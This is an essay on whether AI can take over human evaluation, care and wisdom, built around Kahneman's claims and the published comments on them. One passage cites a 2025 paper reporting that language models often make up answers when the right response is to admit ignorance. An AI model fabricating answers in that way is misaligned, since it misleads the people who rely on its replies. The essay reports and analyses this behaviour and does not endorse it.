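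Even a perfect record of someone's choices is little help when he faces a new kind of decision. Years of a man's grocery orders reveal very little about whether he would move his mother into his house. A program could guess from what similar people did, but it would then be doing more than removing noise from his choices.

### The university that can predict grades

Organisations have the same difficulty, and often a worse one, because they may not know what they want. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, gives the example of a university that uses AI to choose its students. It has records of past applicants and their later grades, so it can predict a new applicant's grades fairly well, though it lacks grades for everyone it rejected. But it doesn't know how much those grades are worth to it. Its reputation and finances depend on whether its graduates become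 "inspiring, successful, and ethical people", and nobody is sure how that relates to grades.

Kahneman's program could learn from observing admissions officers which qualities they reward, and then apply their preferences more consistently than they do. This would not show whether the officers are right to reward those qualities.

Prat concludes that better prediction should push university leaders to ask deeper questions about their goals, and that big data cannot answer those questions. The second claim is a little too strong, because a university could follow its graduates for thirty years and learn a good deal about which students became successful. But the data would arrive very late, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give success relative to ethics.

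Prat also sees a problem for the people in charge. A university can easily judge its admissions director by the grades of the students she admits, but she may then neglect everything else. Improving the university's long-term reputation is the right goal, but her progress towards it is hard to measure. He suggests that as AI makes prediction easier, organisations should shift their rewards towards good evaluation.

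His other objection is that people react to being judged. A bank trains its fraud detector on past payments and assumes that future ones will look similar. But fraudsters learn what the detector flags and change their behaviour, and honest customers may also change theirs to avoid being refused. Similarly, an industry of consultants studies universities' admissions criteria and coaches applicants to meet them. Nobody has data on how people will behave under a rule that doesn't exist yet, so Prat proposes building a model of how they would respond. Such reactions are a problem for prediction as much as for evaluation, and a machine that applies its rule consistently may be especially vulnerable, because a consistent rule is easier to learn and exploit.

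Goldfarb has since moved towards Kahneman's position. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, he agreed that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict human evaluations, and that people would then move on to higher-level evaluations. He credited the idea to Prat, who argues nearly the opposite in a printed comment. Goldfarb still sees limits, because there may never be enough data, tastes change, and nobody observes what would have happened if a person had chosen differently.

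He also pointed out that firms that buy AI systems already let the makers decide part of what matters, without noticing. Goldfarb advises managers to decide which outcomes they want before they meet the vendors, who will otherwise persuade them to want whatever the product delivers.

### What should the machines aim at?

Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, gives the most thorough answer to the idea that machines could do all the evaluating. He grants Kahneman nearly everything, assuming that machines do every job better than people, including inventing better machines, and that engineers have found fail-safes against machines that act against human welfare. He argues that people will still have important work, because they will have to keep deciding what the machines are for.

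Before that, people will have to settle who owns the machines. Societies normally let inventors grow rich because the prospect of wealth encourages invention. Once machines do the inventing, that reason disappears, and the state could share out their earnings without slowing growth. Francois expects the last generation of human owners to resist, and thinks they might hold on for a long time with the help of very clever machines. He adds that the countries most likely to reach that point first are those that protect property and tax success lightly, and their values may make them the least willing to share.

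Francois thinks narrow machines need little supervision. A system that reads cancer scans has a clear goal, and doctors can check whether it meets it. A whole economy of machines that redesign themselves needs more supervision, because any goal people give them will go out of date. He imagines a society that in 2035 tells its machines to maximise human welfare, counting animals only where their treatment affects people. By 2050, the machines will have spent fifteen years inventing things in pursuit of that goal. But people may have learned more about animal brains, or simply grown richer and changed their values, and may want other mammals to count as much as themselves. Or they may have come to think that machines matter for their own sake.

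Somebody then has to find out what the machines have been doing and explain it to citizens, many of whom have no technical training. Others have to work out what the citizens now want and change the machines' instructions. Machines can help at every stage, but Francois thinks people cannot leave the process to them, because people are debating which goals the machines should follow. He expects this political work to occupy most human labour, especially in societies that give everyone a say.

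His second reason is that society has no settled goal to hand over, even at a single moment. He cites Arrow's impossibility theorem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining everyone's rankings into one ranking for society can always meet a few modest conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result.

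The theorem Francois relies on applies to any rule, whether a parliament or a computer carries it out, so it gives no reason to think people would combine their preferences better than a machine would. The argument from changing values also has a gap, because programmers need not give a machine the fixed goals of 2035. They could tell it to do whatever citizens want at the time, and it might detect the new concern for animals before the politicians did.

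The remaining argument is about authority. Even if a machine might predict perfectly how the citizens of 2050 would vote, they could still reasonably insist on voting. Francois comes close to saying this when he writes that delegating these decisions would not be prudent even if it were possible. He is less convincing about the amount of work involved, because a society could keep the final say with a few elections and a small staff of inspectors.

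This answers Kahneman's claim that evaluation need not be reserved for people, at least where a society is choosing its common aims. Kahneman was talking about who would evaluate more accurately, and accuracy doesn't settle who is entitled to decide. But Francois's argument doesn't apply to the program that chooses for one person. Someone who asks it to choose her pension fund and can overrule it keeps her authority and may well get a better pension. Francois also assumes that machines could eventually outperform people at any task with a defined goal.

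### The other comments

Rebecca Henderson and Mara Lederman raise concerns about AI that go beyond its accuracy. Henderson (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox"*, reports that the strategy chief of a very large accounting firm told her the firm planned to hire 75 percent fewer graduates within four to five years, as AI took over auditing. She worries about those graduates, and about the millions of drivers whom self-driving vehicles might put out of work, and warns that without help for them a public backlash could slow AI's spread. Lederman (2019), in *Comment on "The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics"*, warns researchers that their data will increasingly come from decisions made by algorithms, often for reasons that even the firms using them cannot explain. That would complicate Kahneman's program too, since a record of someone's purchases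 partly reflects what other programs showed her.

Mitchell (2019), in *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"*, asks whether AI mainly makes innovation cheaper, which would often weaken the case for strong intellectual property rights, or imitation cheaper, which would typically strengthen it. Chevalier (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization"*, considers using antitrust law to make dominant firms share essential data, and cautions that this could discourage them from collecting it, though sharing could also help new firms innovate.

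Some discussants' contributions appear in the book as chapters rather than comments. Manuel Trajtenberg discussed a paper by the economic historian Joel Mokyr at the conference and used it as the starting point for a chapter on the politics of AI. Agrawal and colleagues describe the result as something between a stand-alone chapter and a discussion. Tyler Cowen and Betsey Stevenson have chapters of their own.

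## Is anything reserved for people, even emotional care and wisdom?

Francois thought the authority to choose society's goals should be reserved for people. Kahneman was talking about ability when he claimed that nothing is reserved for people. He reasoned that if the brain is only a computer, a machine with enough data should eventually be able to do whatever a brain does. He asked the audience to imagine what AI might be like in fifty years.

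If the brain is a physical system, it is hard to deny that some other physical system could match it. But we can't infer from this when one will. Birds were proof that things heavier than air can fly, but nobody in 1850 could have used them to predict when people would. Kahneman based his timing on how fast AI had been improving at tasks such as Go, and fast progress on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

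The argument also assumes sufficient data, which may not always exist. In the Clearer Thinking interview *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021), Kahneman described a competition to predict events in children's lives, such as whether a family would be evicted that year. The researchers had thousands of facts about each child, but lacked information such as whom a teenager was going out with that day. He said the best of about 160 entrants reached roughly 57 percent accuracy, where guessing would have given 50. Kahneman concluded that neither people nor algorithms can predict such events accurately. The example therefore shows a limit on what machines can do, but not an ability reserved for people.

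### Can a machine go beyond its data?

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, quote Kahneman's remarks and reject them. They argue that AI predicts from past data, while people form theories about causes and then act on the world to test them. Their main example is how children learn language. They estimate that developers trained the language models of early 2024 on about 13 trillion words or word pieces. A child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, about 350,000 times fewer, yet says things it has never heard. Felin and Holweg think the child must be building something like a theory of the language.

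They imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything scientists had published. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so they expect the model would have called Galileo deluded. It might well have endorsed astrology, which respected astronomers had defended in print.

Felin and Holweg's longer example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in front of a crowd nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Anyone who matched their beliefs to this evidence would have given up. The Wrights had a theory that flight required lift, propulsion and steering, and they used it to decide which experiments to run. Felin and Holweg use the term "data–belief asymmetry" for a belief that goes beyond the existing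 evidence and leads someone to look for more.

They admit they picked the flight example "opportunistically". Many inventors who ignored the evidence were wrong. Most educated people in 1633 would also have failed the Galileo test, so it separates Galileo from his contemporaries as much as people from machines. Their quotation also combines two of Kahneman's claims. He advised replacing people with algorithms because people's judgments are noisy, and he was not suggesting that an algorithm should have invented the aeroplane.

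A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, contradicts Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model is "not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Claude could not have copied it from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that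 he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

In a footnote, Felin and Holweg acknowledge that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they consider human. So their disagreement with Kahneman is mostly about the AI of 2024, while he was talking about the next fifty years.

Felin and Holweg also rank finding a good problem above solving one. The proof is weaker evidence on this point, because Bernhard Riemann supplied the problem and a mathematical proof doesn't require experiments. The two automated psychology systems of June 2026 come closer to what Felin and Holweg had in mind, since the systems proposed theories and ran experiments to test them, but psychologists still chose the topics.

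Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or score a game of Go, but no comparable check exists for comforting a widow or advising someone whether to leave a marriage. Success at Go, or even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is therefore weak evidence about care and wisdom. The chasm doesn't show that machines will never be good at them, and Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly.

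### Would people accept care from a machine?

LeCun had said that people would always prefer emotional contact with other people. That is a claim about what people want, but Kahneman answered it largely by describing what robots would be able to do. If someone values a kind word because a friend took the trouble to say it, a machine cannot provide the same thing by choosing better words.

AI does well at recognising emotions in written tests. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six language models did on five standard tests, which ask what someone in a described situation probably feels or what would help. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in the tests' original validation studies.

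Kahneman claimed that AI already read faces better than people do. But naming an expression is different from knowing the feeling behind it. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people express the same emotion with different faces, and different emotions with similar ones. For example, someone may scowl because she is concentrating.

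People also rate AI's replies as caring. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read about other people's experiences and compared replies to those experiences. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than replies from people the researchers had selected, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. However, the participants were evaluating the replies as third parties and were not being comforted themselves.

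*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies of people receiving comfort, with 6,282 participants. They described their own emotional situations and got replies that AI had written. Those who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and it left them feeling better. If they suspected that the person had used AI, the reply lost some of its value. When participants wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human.

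The two results are compatible, because AI may write the better reply and people may still value a reply more when they think a human wrote it. LeCun was therefore right about a current preference, which doesn't depend on AI writing badly. Neither study can support his claim that it will "always" exist, because people who grow up confiding in machines may feel differently.

Kahneman predicted that faces, especially babylike ones, would make people respond emotionally to robots. Paro, a furry robot that looks like a baby seal, is a good test of this. In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 40 residents of a care facility to sessions with Paro or to other activities for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the others. Residents also touched and talked to the robot more than they did the facility's dog.

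A larger trial suggests that Paro's robotic features may matter less than its fur. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Some had Paro for 15 minutes three times a week, some had a Paro with its robotic features switched off, and some had usual care. Video recordings showed that the working robot increased pleasure and reduced agitation compared with usual care, though a standard questionnaire found no difference in agitation. The working robot's only advantage over the switched-off seal was that people looked at it and talked to it more.

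So old people respond to robots, as Kahneman expected. Neither trial shows that they would prefer a robot to their children, because neither offered that choice. Paro also does nothing like the work of a carer. A carer may have to persuade someone to take a pill or stop driving, and the "always pleasant" robot Kahneman imagined might be bad at that.

Kahneman gave a better reason to expect robots to improve in April 2018, when he told the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that whatever one household robot learned about people, all of them would learn, as with self-driving cars. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Future of Work* (2018), he expected their emotional intelligence to grow very rapidly once such robots existed. Shared learning would help robots understand people, but it would not remove the preference that Rubin and colleagues found.

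### Is wisdom a matter of breadth?

Kahneman had told the novelist that the robot in his love triangle would be wiser than the two humans, because it would frame broadly. (He withheld the novelist's name, saying in the transcript on Equitable Growth that he wasn't sure the man would appreciate his giving it.)

He and Tversky had shown how costly narrow framing can be. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make a choice in each:

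- A, a sure gain of $240, or B, a 25 percent chance to gain $1,000 and a 75 percent chance to gain nothing
- C, a sure loss of $750, or D, a 75 percent chance to lose $1,000 and a 25 percent chance to lose nothing

Most people chose A (84 percent) and D (87 percent), and 73 percent chose both. Only 3 percent chose B and C. Adding up the pairs gives this:

| Choices | With a 25 percent chance | With a 75 percent chance |
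|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

B and C together are $10 better than A and D, whether things go well or badly. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a second group the pairs already added up, everyone chose B and C. The popular choices, A and D, each look sensible alone. A is worth $10 less than B on average, but it is certain. D loses the same as C on average, but offers a chance of losing nothing. The mistake appears only when someone adds the options together, which is trivial for a computer.

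Language models don't necessarily frame choices broadly, though Kahneman assumed machines would do so automatically. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments designed to reveal human biases. The large advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally, but answers to questions about preferences became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced. The paired gambles test preferences, since the odds are stated, so a better model might be more likely to choose A and D.

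Telling the models to decide rationally did reduce their biases, but biases are much harder to reduce in people. In an interview with the Observer (Adams, 2021, *Daniel Kahneman ‘Clearly AI is going to win’*), Kahneman said it was sobering how little his own research had improved his judgment.

Even a machine that always framed broadly might not be wise. The gambles list every possible outcome, with its probability and its value in dollars. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that wisdom is for problems without such numbers: "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom." Sometimes the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the outcomes, or the choice will change what the person wants, as having a child may do.

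One of their examples fits Kahneman's definition. A mother whose children are fighting over money persuades them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. Another example fits less easily. A world-class cardiologist is wise because she recognizes what she doesn't know and consults a much more junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

Johnson and colleagues compare five psychological theories of wisdom and two attempts to combine them. Across these accounts, wisdom includes breadth, in the form of attention to other viewpoints and to the long term. It also includes qualities such as concern for other people, control of one's emotions and awareness of the limits of one's knowledge.

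Parts of their account conflict with Kahneman's. They count stories among the tools of wise people, who use them to imagine how a plan could fail, while the robot he describes would be less taken with stories. Considering more things is also not always wiser. They point out that simple rules of thumb can beat a fuller analysis in unfamiliar situations, because ignoring most of the information reduces overfitting.

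They think AI's main weakness is metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. In a May 2025 version of the paper, they wrote that models often made up an answer when the right response was to admit ignorance. But the paper proposes ways to train and test for metacognition, so it doesn't reserve wisdom for people either. A machine might even be able to think more carefully than a person can, since people have limited time and attention.

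A reader of Gans's blog objected that a robot would never be humane, giving the example of one that left the wounded behind because the taxi lacked seat belts. The example partly supports Kahneman's view of wisdom as breadth, because that robot would be framing the problem very narrowly. A broader thinker would weigh the missing seat belts against the bleeding. But the reader was right that being humane also requires caring about people, which breadth doesn't guarantee, since a swindler can consider every consequence of his plan for years ahead and care about none of his victims.

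Kahneman seems to have recognised this. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, recorded in 2018, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether anyone would trust a perfectly rational person who always updated beliefs correctly. Kahneman asked, "Would he be nice?" and said that this was what would matter.

### Did Kahneman change his mind?

Kahneman never withdrew the general claim. He told Cowen it was "an illusion" that people would always be needed. After losing to a computer, the chess champion Garry Kasparov had argued that a grandmaster and a program together would beat either alone. Kahneman said this had been true for a while, until the programs no longer needed the grandmaster. On a podcast from CERN, *Fast and slow AI*, he said he found it hard to imagine anything for which humans are essential "in the domain of intelligence". That wording is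 narrower than his 2017 remarks, which included care and affection.

Kahneman did accept some human involvement, provided the machine made the final decision. He told Brynjolfsson that people could supply impressions but were bad at combining information reliably. The exception he gave Cowen was that a banker could overrule the computer after learning that a loan applicant had just been arrested for fraud, information the computer didn't have. A feeling that the computer was wrong would not justify overruling it.

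By 2020, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Daniel Kahneman*, he was more specific about what AI still lacked. He compared deep learning to fast, automatic human thinking. It matched patterns and anticipated what came next, but it could not reason and had no grasp of causes or meaning. Until someone solved that, he said, its achievements would be "marvelous" but "limited". He also noted that children learn from two or three examples, while a machine needs a million. His criticisms resemble Felin and Holweg's objections, except that he regarded these shortcomings as problems researchers might solve.

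Kahneman thought it would be particularly hard to build a machine that asks a person for help when it needs to. Such a machine would have to detect that it was in trouble without understanding the problem. The cardiologist who consults her junior colleague has this skill, but Kahneman left it out when he defined wisdom as breadth.

In 2017 Kahneman said it was very easy to improve on people. In 2021 he made a more modest claim about simple rules, telling Clearer Thinking that they beat human judgment in many situations, "but never by very much". He expected more from machine learning with large amounts of data.

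The clearest change was his growing concern for people replaced by machines, who are almost absent from his 2017 remarks. Seven months later he told Brynjolfsson that he worried less about biased algorithms than about whether AI would destroy good jobs and create "superfluous people". In 2021 he told Adams that AI was clearly going to win against human intelligence, and he wondered what would happen to human leaders once an AI demonstrably had better business judgment. He expected massive disruption, though he had just said that he had learned never to make forecasts.
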